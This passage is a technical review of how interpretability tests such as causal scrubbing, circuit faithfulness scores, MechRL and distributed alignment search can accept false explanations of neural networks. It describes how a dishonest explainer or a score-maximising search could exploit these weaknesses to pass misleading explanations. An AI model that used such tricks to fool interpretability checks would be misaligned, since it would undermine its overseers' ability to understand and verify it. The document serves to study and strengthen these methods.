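| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

A model that can't compute hashes should guess in EASY mode, where a guess is worth $(2-1)/2 = 0.5$ on average. In HARD mode a guess would be worth $(10-20)/2 = -5$, so it should answer "I don't know" and score 0. Over both modes, its expected score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 = 0.25$$

Suppose an explainer claims that the model outputs its guess in EASY mode and the correct answer in HARD mode. The second half of this claim is false. To scrub the model, the experimenter replaces each input with a random one that has the same output according to the explanation, then scores the model's answer to the replacement as if it were an answer to the original.

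For a HARD round whose correct answer is 1, the permitted replacements are HARD rounds with the same answer and EASY rounds on which the model guesses 1. On the HARD replacements, the model answers "I don't know" and scores 0. On the EASY ones, it answers "1", which is correct for the original round and scores 10. If the model guesses 0 and 1 equally often, both kinds of replacement are equally common, so the average score is 5.

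In an EASY round on which the model guesses 1, the replacements come from the same two groups. Half the time the model still answers "1", worth 0.5 on average, and half the time it answers "I don't know". The average is 0.25, and the expected score of the scrubbed model is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.25 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 5 = 2.625$$

The model's score has gone up more than tenfold, although the model still can't compute a hash. The explanation required the experimenter to compute the hashes when sorting inputs into groups, and the model then received the answers through the choice of replacement.

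Someone who checks whether the two averages match would notice a jump from 0.25 to 2.625, but someone who treats a higher score as better would not. Even with the stricter check, a dishonest explainer can use the surplus to hide omissions, leaving out things the model needs until the score falls back to the right value.

### Inhibition, noise and features that coincide

Chan and colleagues think the same weakness lets other false explanations pass. An explainer ignores something that was making the network perform worse, and the resulting improvement offsets the harm from ignoring something that was making it perform better.

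The simplest case is inhibition, which can also mislead a faithfulness test. Suppose an induction head adds 10 to the right answer's logit, an inhibitory head subtracts 3 and other components add 3, for a total of 10. An explanation that mentions only the induction head also predicts 10. Chan and colleagues didn't expect such exact cancellation to be common. They thought it even less likely when the metric is the loss on the training data, because training tends to remove components that only do harm. But they noted that a researcher who keeps adding helpful components until the total looks right could run into it. An automatic search that maximises the score works in much the same way.

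Noise is less obvious. A network with too few neurons may have to represent two variables with one. Redwood Research considered a neuron that should compute a weighted sum of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ but can only square a sum:

$$(cx_1 + dx_2)^2 = c^2x_1^2 + d^2x_2^2 + 2cd\,x_1x_2$$

The last term is interference between the variables. If they are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, it adds $4c^2d^2$ to the mean squared error. An explainer can honestly call this term unimportant noise. The experimenter then replaces the term with its value on another randomly chosen input, where it has the same variance, and the average loss stays the same.

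However, the method lets the explainer rewrite the network in any way that doesn't change its output, so they may also write the noise as two equal halves, $cd\,x_1x_2 + cd\,x_1x_2$. If the experimenter draws each half from a different input, the halves no longer vary together. Each contributes $c^2d^2$, for a total of $2c^2d^2$, which is half the original damage from the noise. The scrubbed network now does better than the real one, and this improvement can again hide an omission. Something like this seems to have happened with the parenthesis checker, where one change made the explanation more specific but raised its score.

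Features that always occur together can also cause a false pass, even without slack. If the questions about France in a dataset are also the only ones written in French, "this head detects France" and "this head detects French" permit the same swaps, so they get the same score however good the network is. Only data in which one feature appears without the other can distinguish the two explanations. Redwood Research warned that when features merely tend to coincide, the method will hardly penalise an explainer for confusing them. Redwood regards such confusion as a common way for an explanation to be partly correct.

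### True but unspecific

Some explanations pass because they are true, though they contain less information than a reader might assume. Scheurer and colleagues wrote a program that takes two digits from 1 to 9 and checks whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$. They explained it as checking whether $x_0 > x_1$. The error after scrubbing was 0, compared with 0.49 when the labels were shuffled.

The two checks always agree on these inputs. Functions with the same output on every input are *extensionally equivalent*, even if they work in different ways, like two sorting algorithms that produce the same sorted list. When an explainer describes a whole block of a program as a single step, causal scrubbing can't distinguish that description from any extensionally equivalent one. The explanation is consistent with the block computing reciprocals first, so the mistake comes from a reader who assumes that the block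 compares the two numbers directly and that the test has confirmed this.

A commenter on the post pointed out that the method can distinguish two sorting algorithms if the explainer breaks the algorithm into its steps. For example, all 24 orders of the digit sums give the same total, but the explanations named the partial sums, which could be wrong. At the other extreme, Redwood Research noted that if a network performs perfectly, an explainer may replace the entire calculation of its loss with the constant zero, which correctly explains why the loss is zero but is useless.

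An unspecific explanation is dangerous when someone relies on it for untested inputs. For example, when $x_0 = 2$ and $x_1 = -3$, the first number is larger, but $1/2$ is not less than $-1/3$, so the program and its explanation disagree. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that an explanation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

### Why scrubbing is not a proof checker

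A proof checker such as Lean or Coq is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. A mathematician can therefore accept a proof from a stranger or an AI once the checker has passed it. Redwood Research wrote that using causal scrubbing to check explanations in the same way "doesn't work".

Its first reason is that explanations of networks are defeasible, meaning that a further consideration can overturn an argument that was reasonable before. For example, an explanation that mentions only the induction head seems reasonable until someone points out the inhibitory head. By contrast, no later proof of the opposite will overturn a valid proof.

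The second reason is that causal scrubbing treats everything the explainer doesn't mention as unrelated and breaks the connection. Breaking connections can help a network as well as harm it, as the guessing game and the split noise term show, so an explainer who leaves out something important doesn't always lose points.

Redwood Research guessed that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation. It suspected, but did not prove, that the task is NP-hard, which would put it among problems with no known fast general method.

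In a later comment on the post by Scheurer and colleagues, Buck Shlegeris said he regretted presenting the method as a test of explanations. He preferred to say that it derives one strong prediction from an explanation, which researchers can then compare with the truth. A false explanation can make a true prediction, but on this view a failed prediction still counts heavily against an explanation. He had little sympathy for complaints that the method sets the bar too high.

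How much the false passes matter depends on who or what writes the explanations. Chan and colleagues called most of their own examples pathological, and thought that a researcher working in good faith would never propose them and that a reviewer would easily spot them. But they also wanted a procedure that gives correct conclusions without relying on the good will of the person or program searching for explanations. The pathological examples matter for that goal, because nothing steers an optimiser rewarded for the score away from them.

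### Looking at one input at a time

The simplest remedy is to look at the loss on individual inputs before averaging across them. Scheurer and colleagues recommend this, and report that researchers at Redwood had begun to do it. In the XOR example, the average error changes by 0.5 on every input. In the offset sum, the average error goes from 2 to 1 when the last number is 1, and from 2 to 3 when that number is −1.

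This remedy still fails when an inhibiting contribution cancels another contribution on every input. If the contributions are always 10, −3 and 3, an explanation that includes only the 10 gives the correct total every time. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that a close match on one input is also weak evidence, because two very different functions can give the same output there. Adding a correct connection to a circuit can even move its output on that input further from the network's, while bringing the function as a whole closer.

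Causal scrubbing can also accept a false explanation because different outputs can have the same loss. Suppose a network computes $\sin(x)$ and the right answer in the test data is always 0. A scrubbed network that computes $-\sin(x)$ has the same squared error on every input. To detect the difference, the experimenter has to compare the scrubbed network's outputs with those of the intact network instead of comparing both with the right answers.

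Several readers proposed comparing outputs when the method came out, with KL divergence as one way to measure the difference. Redwood Research had considered this and preferred the average loss, because comparing outputs forces the explainer to account for noise. For example, an explanation of a randomly initialised network would have to reproduce every detail of its behaviour, even though the network does nothing interesting. In the neuron with two variables, if the noise term has variance $v$, replacing it with noise from another input leaves the average loss unchanged, but the mean squared difference between the two outputs is $2v$. A researcher who only wants to know why a network performs well might reasonably ignore that difference.

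A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* rejected this defence. A mechanism that makes no difference on average in one dataset may be essential in another, or may ruin the network's performance there, so it isn't noise just because its effects cancel. The commenter also worried that explainers could invent any explanation and dismiss the discrepancies as random fluctuations. This seems right when the explainer is untrusted, because the objection about noise assumes that somebody has already established which parts are noise, and here the explainer is the only source for that.

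A test can compare outputs less strictly. Zhang and colleagues, who tested the indirect-object circuit separately on the network's right answers and its errors, required only that the circuit choose the same answer as the network from a set of candidates. Small changes in probability then don't matter unless they change the choice. The XOR explanation does badly by this measure, because the scrubbed program agrees with the intact program half the time, both where the intact program is right and where it is wrong.

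Another approach is to use the explanation to predict outputs. Causal scrubbing uses the explanation only to decide which swaps to make, so it doesn't detect that the program returns 0 on the input 01 while the explanation gives 1. A method developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford makes the same swap in the network and in the explanation, and checks that both give the same output. This would expose the XOR explanation as false. But Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, compared three such methods and found that each accepts some explanations that another rejects. For example, causal scrubbing can mix activations from more inputs in a single run, so it can catch mistakes that the Stanford method misses.

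None of these comparisons deals with inhibition, because an explanation whose omissions cancel still matches the network's output.

### Worst-case swaps and an adversary

If an explanation is true, every swap it permits should be harmless, alone or in combination. Shlegeris asked why the experimenter should make all the swaps at random when choosing the most damaging permitted ones would be just as fair. In the inhibition example, this exposes the false explanation, because the experimenter can replace the helpful components that the explainer left out and leave the inhibitory head alone, which lowers the logit from 10 to 7.

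He also thought this amounted to a proposal that Redwood Research had already made and had largely credited to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on formal explanations of networks. In that proposal, an adversary may add detail to the explanation. The experimenter combines the two versions with an operation called *join*, which permits a swap only if both versions do, and then scrubs at random as usual. If the added detail changes the score considerably, the original explanation left out something that matters. In the guessing game, the adversary would add that the mode matters. The experimenter could then swap HARD rounds only with other HARD rounds, and the score would fall from 2.625 back to 0.25.

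Another commenter doubted that the two ideas were equivalent, and the small programs support this doubt. The table gives the mean error or score in each case, calculated from the programs' definitions. The adversary can only narrow the groups of inputs that count as interchangeable.

| | XOR (error) | Offset sum (error) | Guessing game (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact program | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
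| Random swaps | 0.5 | 2 | 2.625 |
| Most damaging swaps | 1 | 3 | −0.25 |
| Random swaps after the adversary adds detail | 0.75 | 2 | 0.25 |

For XOR, the adversary adds that the first bit matters when the second bit is 1. The program then keeps its errors on 01 and 11, and still gets 00 and 10 wrong half the time. The adversary fails on the offset sum. The error there is 2 plus the replacement for the last number minus the original, and it is never negative. Within any group of interchangeable inputs, replacements and originals have the same average, so the mean error is 2 however the adversary draws the groups. Choosing the most damaging swaps works because the replacements no longer have to be random.

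In the discussion, one of the post's authors pointed out that the maximum used in worst-case testing is less smooth than the average and probably gives less information about how wrong an explanation is. A nearly correct explanation with one rare exception could score as badly as a worthless one. However, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who searched for the worst inputs for three published circuits, argued that such cases can help researchers improve a circuit as well as judge it.

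Redwood Research believed that adding an adversary would solve all the counterexamples Redwood had presented, but it didn't know how to combine two explanations in general. Combining them is easy when both explainers represent the network as the same graph. However, each explainer may rewrite the network into any equivalent form, and the two rewritten graphs can have incompatible structures. Forbidding rewrites would severely limit the method, since even the induction-head experiments depended on splitting a head's output into two terms. ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for some time without solving it.

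The proposal left two other questions open. It does not reward specificity, so an explainer could avoid being caught in an error by claiming that everything matters. Redwood Research tentatively suggested a budget that limits how much an explanation may restrict the swaps. Explanations that survive an adversary may also be too long and detailed for a person to understand. This worried Redwood Research less, because in many of the uses it had in mind, other programs would read the explanations. Those programs would depend entirely on the test to have caught the false ones.

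## Equal-sized circuits ranked in the wrong order

A test that sometimes accepts a false explanation could still be useful for choosing between two, as long as the better one scores higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked whether the better one does in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They compared only circuits of the same size, because a larger circuit can score higher just by leaving less of the network ablated.

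### Two scores for each circuit

Geng and colleagues measured faithfulness as the KL divergence between the intact network $M$ and the circuit $C$, with a minus sign so that higher is better:

$$F(C) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(M(x) \,\|\, C(x)\big)\right]$$

They averaged over 100 prompts and calculated $F$ three times, replacing everything outside the circuit with resampled values, means or zeros.

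Their second score, $Q$, is the share of answers on which the circuit and the intact network agree, including answers that the network gets wrong. They measured it on 100 other prompts, always with resampling, and gave each prompt three different donors. (One task needed a looser rule, explained below.)

A pair of circuits is *misranked* if the circuit with the higher $Q$ has the lower $F$. The misranking rate is the fraction of all pairs, including ties, that are misranked. A score unrelated to $Q$ would misrank about half of the untied pairs.

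The team used fourteen tasks. Four involve language models in which people had already worked out a circuit by hand: the indirect-object task, completing Python documentation, predicting the letters of an acronym, and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and any ending above 17 counts as correct for $Q$. The other ten tasks use known-answer networks from Gupta and colleagues.

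To test the score without a search algorithm, Geng and colleagues made candidate circuits themselves. They took each reference circuit, removed some of its connections at random and added the same number from outside the circuit. For acronyms, they swapped whole heads instead of connections. The swaps ranged from a single connection to 75% of the circuit, usually with 30 random versions of each size. The table shows how often $F$ misranked two of these edited circuits. The figures in parentheses are the average differences in $Q$ within misranked pairs, in percentage points.

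| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On Greater-Than under zero ablation, the higher-scoring circuit in a pair was the better one slightly less than half the time. When the score misranked a pair, choosing the higher-scoring circuit lost a quarter of the network's answers on average.

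Whether mean or zero ablation misranked fewer pairs of circuits depended on the metric. Geng and colleagues compared the hand-made indirect-object circuit with edited versions of it. When they scored the pairs by KL divergence, mean ablation misranked 33.9% and zero ablation 3.9%, but by logit difference, mean ablation misranked 5.0% of the same pairs and zero ablation 78.9%.

Mean ablation misranked moderately damaged versions of the indirect-object circuit more often than badly damaged ones. When the team swapped 48 of the circuit's 963 connections, average agreement with the network fell from 99.0% to 94.7%, and mean ablation misranked 25 of the 30 comparisons between the original and the edited versions. When they swapped half of the connections, average agreement fell to 53.0%, and mean ablation misranked none of the 30.

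In the known-answer networks, misranking rates for pairs of edited circuits ranged from 0.7% to 16.3% under resampling and from 8.4% to 70.2% under zero ablation. In one network, zero ablation misranked 71.7% of comparisons with the known circuit, and the circuits it ranked higher had a $Q$ 61 points lower on average. These zero-ablation errors may have the same cause as the false fails that Gupta and colleagues saw with that method, which removes constants that the rest of the network may depend on.

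### Circuits from automatic searches

In practice, researchers are more likely to choose among circuits that a search algorithm has found. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known algorithm, ACDC, to automate the slowest part of finding a circuit by hand. ACDC starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the signal from a corrupted prompt and measures how much the KL divergence from the intact network rises. If the rise is below a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection. Each removal is a very simple causal scrubbing test of the claim that one more connection doesn't matter.

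On Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections, and all 68 were in the circuit researchers had found by hand. On other tasks, its results depended heavily on the threshold, the metric and the replacement value. It tended to miss the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit. In a toy OR network, it found only one of the two heads, because it had already removed the first head when it tested the second.

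ACDC needs a separate run of the network for every connection it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate based on the gradient, which measures how quickly the metric $L$ changes as a signal $e$ changes:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

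This method, called edge attribution patching (EAP), scores every connection after two forward runs and one backward run. Its estimates were rough, accounting for only 27% of the variance in the effects of real patching in the Python documentation task. EAP still recovered the hand-made circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. A refinement called EAP-IG, from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean signals. Another method, Edge-SP, uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep.

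Geng and colleagues ran each of the four methods 30 times on each task, cut every resulting circuit to the size of the reference circuit, and compared pairs of circuits from the same method. On the four language-model tasks, $F$ under resampling ranked 13.2% of pairs from Edge-SP in the wrong order, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. With mean ablation, the rate for EAP-IG rose to 46.2%.

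These rates are higher than those for the edited circuits, but the losses from choosing the wrong circuit were smaller because the search methods had mostly found decent ones. Under resampling, the average loss was between 0.9 and 2.0 points, depending on the method. The losses could still be large under zero ablation, where misranked pairs from Edge-SP differed by 11.8 points on average.

Changing the metric made little difference overall. Across all four methods under resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, logit difference 16.4% and a similar measure based on probabilities 17.6%. Agreement between the metrics didn't guarantee a good choice, since all three ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, counting each pair once for each kind of ablation.

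### Components that compute on altered inputs

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call *context distortion*. The circuit's components normally receive some of their inputs from the complement. Ablating the complement changes those inputs, so the score partly measures how well the components work with altered inputs.

Suppose a component outside two candidate circuits always outputs 1. Circuit A multiplies the right signal by that 1, while circuit B doesn't use the 1 and computes a cruder version of the signal. A does better in normal operation and also under resampling, because the replacement value, taken from another input, is still 1. Zero ablation changes the 1 to 0, so A outputs 0 and B gets the higher score.

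Resampling can cause trouble too, through what Li and Janson call spoofing.

To test this explanation, the team selected 100 misranked pairs from the search results. The circuits in each pair differed in $Q$ by at least half a point, and $F$ ranked them in the wrong order on both sets of prompts. The team then restored some of the intact network's signals in the complement, left every other replacement in place, and checked whether the better circuit now had the higher $F$.

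They restored signals in groups, each containing the ablated connections into one component. For each pair, they made ten random attempts with 80% of the groups, ten with 40%, and so on down to 5%. To count as a correction, a restoration had to reverse the order on the first set of prompts and again on the second. They corrected 96 of the 100 misrankings, including 49 of the 50 that had occurred under resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, which typically meant the connections into a single component.

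This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the altered inputs, but weaker evidence that altered inputs specifically favour worse circuits. Restoring the network's own signals should make both circuits behave more like the intact network, which could bring their scores close enough for small changes to reverse the order. Each pair also got up to 50 attempts. If each attempt had an even chance of reversing the order, at least one of the first ten would do so 99.9% of the time.

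Checking the result on new prompts guards against restorations that work only by luck on one set of prompts. In 95 cases, checking the first successful restoration at each level was enough. But the team ran no matched random controls. The most useful control would be to apply the same search to correctly ranked pairs. If the search also overturned 96% of those rankings, the experiment would show only that the rankings are fragile.

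Other work supports part of the explanation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside the network's normal range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later components. But the paper constructs examples in which the unusual activations switch on a hidden pathway, so the network behaves as the explanation being tested predicts, but for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason, so the two cases are hard to tell apart.

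### Is the circuit with the lower Q really worse?

Everything so far treats $Q$ as the standard, but $Q$ also comes from an intervention test, one that uses resampling. A high misranking rate under zero ablation therefore means only that zero ablation and resampling disagree, and someone who trusted zero ablation more could blame resampling. Running a circuit requires replacing the rest of the network with something, so no version of $Q$ is neutral.

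This objection doesn't apply to misrankings under resampling, where both scores use the same kind of replacement. But some of those misrankings may be harmless, because KL divergence and $Q$ measure different things. Suppose the intact network gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. One circuit gives them 49% and 51%, and another gives them 99% and 1%. The first circuit has a KL divergence of only 0.0008, but its top answer is "John", which is wrong. The second has a KL divergence of about 1.57, but its top answer is right. On this prompt $F$ is higher for the first circuit and $Q$ is higher for the second, and neither score is obviously wrong. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can disagree in this way.

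Many of the differences in $Q$ are also tiny. Among the circuits from search methods, the median loss under resampling was 0.67 points on the language-model tasks, or two answers out of 300 for a task with one answer per prompt. The team set no minimum difference when counting misrankings, so a new set of prompts might well have reversed many of these pairs. The table below shows how many of the misrankings on the language-model tasks involved a loss of at least five points.

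| Source of circuits | Ablation | Misranked pairs | Loss of at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | Resampling | 2,879 | 333 (12%) |
| Random edits | Zero | 16,234 | 10,607 (65%) |
| Search methods | Resampling | 959 | 36 (4%) |
| Search methods | Zero | 2,192 | 506 (23%) |

The rates of 13.2% to 24.4% for search methods are therefore less serious than they sound for someone who only wants a circuit that gives the network's answers. However, serious mistakes do occur under resampling. In one known-answer network, $F$ misranked 4.5% of pairs of edited circuits, and the misranked pairs differed by 11.6 points on average.

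A more basic problem is that $Q$ measures behaviour, not mechanism. The hand-made indirect-object circuit has a $Q$ of 99.0%, although it misses most of GPT-2 small's rare errors. In one of the known-answer networks, circuits with three-quarters of their connections swapped at random still agreed with the network on 90.2% of answers.

The problem is clearest in the ten known-answer networks. In nine of them, the average EAP-IG circuit had a higher $Q$ than the known circuit. In three of those nine, every EAP-IG circuit had a higher $Q$, but the known circuit had a higher $F$ under zero ablation in all 85 comparisons. All 85 count as errors under the definition of misranking, but if the goal is to find the mechanism, the zero-ablation ranking was correct each time.

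Geng and colleagues acknowledge that matching a network's behaviour doesn't prove that a circuit is the real mechanism. They claim to have shown that faithfulness can fail to pick the circuit that better reproduces the behaviour, and the large losses in the edited circuits support this claim. The experiments can't show how often a faithfulness score leads to the wrong mechanism, since that would require ranking circuits by their distance from the known one.

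### Training an agent on the score

A person choosing between two finished circuits can make this mistake once, but a search algorithm can repeat it because it makes a similar choice at every step. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to make those choices. In this method, an agent tries actions and learns to take those that earn the most reward.

MechRL's agent works on GPT-2 small. EAP-IG first selects the 3,000 most promising of the 32,000 connections, and the agent then removes connections from this set. At each step it can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, remove all the remaining connections out of one component, or stop. It can't restore anything that it has removed. After each cut, the system replaces the missing signals with those from a corrupted prompt and measures faithfulness as

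$$f = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}}{D_{\text{KL, all cut}}}$$

where the denominator is the KL divergence after every connection has been cut. A perfect match scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. For any one behaviour, this puts circuits in the same order as Geng and colleagues' $F$ would if the corrupted prompts served as donors.

The reward combines faithfulness with size. A circuit that keeps $k$ of the $K = 3{,}000$ connections has the value

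$$\Phi = \left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right) - 5\max(0,\ \tau - f)$$

and the agent's reward for each cut is the change in $\Phi$. The target $\tau$ is the faithfulness of the full set of 3,000, which was between 0.85 and 1.00 depending on the behaviour.

Khadka describes the target as a near-hard constraint, but the formula lets the agent trade faithfulness for a smaller circuit. Removing 600 connections adds $600/3000 = 0.2$ to the reward, and letting $f$ fall 0.04 below the target subtracts $5 \times 0.04 = 0.2$, so the two cancel. If the agent can remove more than 600 connections for the same drop in $f$, its reward rises. The reward doesn't depend on what the components do or on whether the circuit gives the same answers as the network.

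Khadka trained one agent on twelve behaviours: four versions each of the indirect-object task, Greater-Than and Python documentation. Without further training, the agent then found circuits with 480 to 1,175 connections for seven new behaviours, such as completing a simple syllogism or naming a country's capital. The syllogism circuit had the lowest faithfulness, at 0.83. After brief extra training on each behaviour, faithfulness ranged from 0.89 to 0.995, and the syllogism circuit shrank from 1,175 connections to 290.

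To check whether the agent had learned something general, Khadka trained new agents from scratch on each behaviour for more than twice as long as the original agent's extra training. Their circuits were 1.3 to 3.3 times larger than the original agent's. The original agent also did more than follow EAP-IG's ranking. A circuit of the same size based on that ranking would have left out between 30% and 50% of the connections the agent kept, and deleting those connections lowered faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours.

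ACDC still found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviours when its target faithfulness was at least 0.9. The table shows four of these behaviours.

| Behaviour | ACDC: connections | ACDC: faithfulness | MechRL: connections | MechRL: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 | 0.90 | 1,123 | 0.96 |
| Greater-Than | 84 | 0.94 | 464 | 0.98 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 0.93 | 290 | 0.92 |
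| Country's capital | 113 | 0.72 | 650 | 0.89 |

MechRL needed about 2,500 runs of GPT-2 for each behaviour, compared with 3,400 to 20,000 for ACDC. But training the agent took about 600,000 runs, and the extra training took about 40,000 more for each new behaviour. Khadka does not claim an overall saving and presents the result as evidence that an agent can learn circuit discovery as a reusable skill.

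### Three checks against exploiting the reward

Khadka recognised that an agent trained on a faithfulness score might find circuits that score well without being the real mechanism. MechRL therefore includes three checks:

- *Recovery*: does the circuit contain the components that people had already identified for the behaviour?
- *Necessity*: does the behaviour disappear when the circuit is ablated in the full network?
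- *Specificity*: does a random circuit of the same size fail?

The circuits did well on all three. Six of the new behaviours had published components, and the circuits contained most or all of those components, for example 11 of 12 for matching a verb to its subject. Ablating the circuits reduced faithfulness to between −0.05 and 0.04, and random circuits scored 0.00.

The recovery check is easy to pass with circuits this large, although it has the advantage that its answers come from people instead of the reward. In GPT-2 small, each head takes part in more than 400 of the 32,000 connections. If a head counts as recovered when any of its connections remains, a random set of 480 connections would recover any particular head more than 99% of the time. The random circuits in the specificity check, which had no faithfulness, would probably have passed the recovery check too.

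The necessity and specificity checks can expose a circuit unrelated to the behaviour, but they are less useful for detecting one that is partly wrong. A circuit with hundreds of unnecessary connections can pass both, because ablating it also removes the parts that matter, and making a random circuit equally large does not improve it. The damaged indirect-object circuits that outscored the original under mean ablation would probably pass too, because they kept 95% of its connections. Both checks also rely on the faithfulness score that the agent was trained to raise. Khadka used only 20 pairs of prompts for each behaviour.

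Conmy and colleagues had used a check that MechRL doesn't include, which tests the search method instead of the finished circuit. They shuffled a network's weights so that the network lost the behaviour, then searched it for a circuit that matched the original network's output. A method that succeeds must be assembling the behaviour from whatever parts are available. Two older methods made some progress on the shuffled network under zero ablation, which suggests that they can find circuits that don't exist.

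MechRL also uses faithfulness to choose its final circuit for each behaviour, keeping the most faithful one from the agent's sixteen attempts. None of the three checks would show whether one of the other fifteen reproduced GPT-2's answers better.

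## Patching a direction inside a layer: explanations fitted to the test

Khadka's agent chose which connections to keep, but it couldn't change the intervention used to score them. Other searches optimise the intervention itself. Researchers use them for explanations more specific than a list of components, such as the claim that a network stores a variable along one direction in a layer's activations. They usually find the direction by training it until a patch along it changes the output as the explanation predicts, then offer the same kind of patch as evidence.

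### Swapping one variable

Each of these explanations is an algorithm that someone can run alongside the network. An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the explanation is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. For the *base* input 1, 3, 5, the algorithm's intermediate sum is 4 and its output is 9. For the *source* input 4, 5, 6, the intermediate sum is 9. Replacing the 4 with this 9 in the base run changes the algorithm's output to 9 + 5 = 14.

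In an *interchange intervention*, the experimenter makes the corresponding swap in the network by copying the activations that supposedly hold the intermediate sum from the source run into the base run, then checks whether the network also outputs 14. This is activation patching with a more exact prediction, because the algorithm specifies what the new output should be. Unlike the swaps in causal scrubbing, many of these swaps should change the output. If the network and the algorithm agree under every such swap, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

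Complete agreement is rare, so researchers report the share of swaps on which the two agree, called *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA):

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,N(b_i;\ Z \leftarrow Z(s_i)) = A(b_i;\ V \leftarrow V(s_i))\,\big]$$

$N$ is the network, $A$ is the algorithm, and $b_i$ and $s_i$ are the base and source inputs. $Z$ stands for the activations that supposedly hold the algorithm's variable $V$. Each term is 1 if the two outputs match after the swap and 0 otherwise.

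### Learning which direction to swap

A variable doesn't need neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network that checks whether two inputs are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20° - x_2\sin 20°, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20° + x_2\cos 20°$$

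The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8, which gives the correct answer for every input. Suppose the explanation is that $h_1$ holds the first input and $h_2$ the second. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), swapping in the source's $h_1$ changes $h_1$ from −0.34 to 0.60. The algorithm then predicts "true", but the network still outputs "false" because the total is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. If the experimenter instead undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and rotates back, the network outputs "true", because the first input is stored across both neurons.

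Geiger and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which finds such a rotation by gradient descent. Training adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights, so that after each swap the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presented a later version, Boundless DAS, which also learns how many dimensions to swap.

DAS reached an IIA of 100% on both tasks in the original paper. In one, a language model judged whether a sentence implied another that differed by one word, such as "mammal" in place of "dog". The algorithm had a variable for whether the first word implied the second, and DAS found a representation that matched it perfectly. But Geiger and colleagues then showed that this representation split into two parts, each of which held the identity of one word, so the network had stored the two words rather than the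 relation between them. An algorithm can therefore score perfectly even when it is a wrong description of what the network has stored.

### A direction the network doesn't use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a trained direction can pass the test even if the network never uses it. For example, a network could have two neurons. The first, $h_1$, is 1 if some feature is present and −1 if it is absent, but its output weight is 0. The second, $h_2$, has an output weight of 1 but is always 0, so the network's output is 0 on every input.

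To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, the experimenter replaces only the part of the base activation that lies along $v$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

Take $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, a source of (1, 0) and a base of (−1, 0). The parts along $v$ are $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$, which differ by $\sqrt2$, so

$$h_{\text{patched}} = (-1,0) + \sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0,1)$$

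The diagonal patch moves the output from 0 to 1, or from 0 to −1 with the source and base exchanged. It does this by using the difference in $h_1$ to change $h_2$, which misleadingly suggests that the direction stores the feature and controls the output. Patching $h_1$ alone has no effect because its output weight is 0, and patching $h_2$ alone has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. Copying both neurons gives (1, 0), which also leaves the output at 0. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like $h_1$ *disconnected* and one like $h_2$ *dormant*.

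Transformers can have many disconnected directions. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden activations and then compresses them to 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of the hidden activation space have no effect on the layer's output.

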